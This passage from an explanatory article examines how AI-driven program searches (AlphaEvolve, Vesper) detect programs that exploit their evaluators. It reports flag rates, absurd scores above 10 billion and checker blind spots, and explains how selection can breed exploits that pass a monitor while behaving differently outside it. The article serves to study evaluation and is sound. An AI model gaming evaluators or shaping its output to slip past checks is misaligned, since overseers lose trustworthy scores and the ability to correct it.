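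Fully retraining the finalists removes much of the luck from the final choice, which is why Real and colleagues enlarged and retrained their 20 best networks. But luck still inflates the best retest score. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good networks, the best one scored about 94.65%, although its true accuracy was 94.0%. If the researchers retrain the top 20 and report the best new result, they can expect about 94.37%, which is still too high. To get an unbiased figure, they would have to train the retest's winner once more and report the new score.

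### Reviewing the set-up before the search

All these measurements take time, and a long AlphaEvolve run can make thousands of calls to a language model over several days. Google DeepMind therefore added two checks to the interface that the 11 mathematicians used. Users can run their starting program and evaluator in an isolated sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A language model, called the critique agent, also reviews the set-up. Its prompt describes patterns that led to exploits in the AlphaEvolve team's earlier experiments.

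*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* says that the critique agent was effective at spotting common exploits in advance, and that users found it helpful. But exploits still often appeared during the search, so users continued to launch short trial runs, watch them, and restart with a revised evaluator. The paper gives no figures for how many exploits the agent caught or how often it raised a false alarm, and it acknowledges that the evidence for simple tools like this one is limited.

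### Removing suspected exploits during the search

Reviewing programs during the search makes it possible to respond to what they do. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, in which coding agents write the programs. After a program is scored, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

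The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles. They ran each version twice with the same budget of 40 million tokens. The table shows the versions in which agents had no access to a database of earlier attempts. For the runs without the second agent, the valid scores exclude anything above 3.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
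|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, the second agent kept absurd scores out of the results, but a rule that rejects any score above 2.88 would have done the same. The reviews also used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The best valid scores don't support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that detection by the second agent improved the results for the stronger model. The best valid packing was equally good without the second agent. When agents could consult the database, the second agent flagged 16.6% of their programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower than without detection.

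The researchers don't report how many exploits the second agent missed or how many honest programs it flagged. In four runs with the weaker model, with and without the database, the second agent flagged none of about 376 programs. If none of these contained an exploit, the false alarm rate on such programs is probably below 1%. It could be higher for the more complicated programs that a stronger model writes.

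There is no similar way to estimate how many exploits the second agent missed. It used the weaker model in every test, so it was reviewing programs written by a more capable model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models produce more exploits and therefore need more checking, but they compared only two models on one problem.

### When selection acts on the checker

When a check determines which programs can become parents, it is effectively part of the fitness function. Programs then benefit from passing the check, whether or not they behave the same way outside it. Ofria's organisms are the clearest example, because selection favoured those that replicated slowly during the test and faster outside it.

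How much this matters depends on why the checker misses exploits. Suppose it misses 10% of them. If it misses at random, a line of exploits that is checked afresh in each of five generations has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing every check. But if the checker always misses exploits written in a certain way, and offspring inherit that way of writing, the line passes every time. After a few generations, nearly all the remaining exploits will belong to such a line, and a checker that caught 90% of exploits at the start will catch almost none.

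A high detection rate on a fixed set of examples therefore doesn't show how well a checker will work during a search. To find that out, researchers would have to take programs that passed the checker late in a run and examine them with a method that had not influenced selection. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report such a test.

AlphaEvolve's critique agent largely avoids this problem because it finishes its review before the search produces any candidates, but it can't respond to exploits that appear later. Checking only the final candidates also avoids influencing selection, though it lets exploits spread during the run. Researchers can use one checker to remove exploits during the search and save a different one for the end. But if they keep revising and rerunning the search until the saved checker finds nothing, they are also selecting for exploits that it misses.
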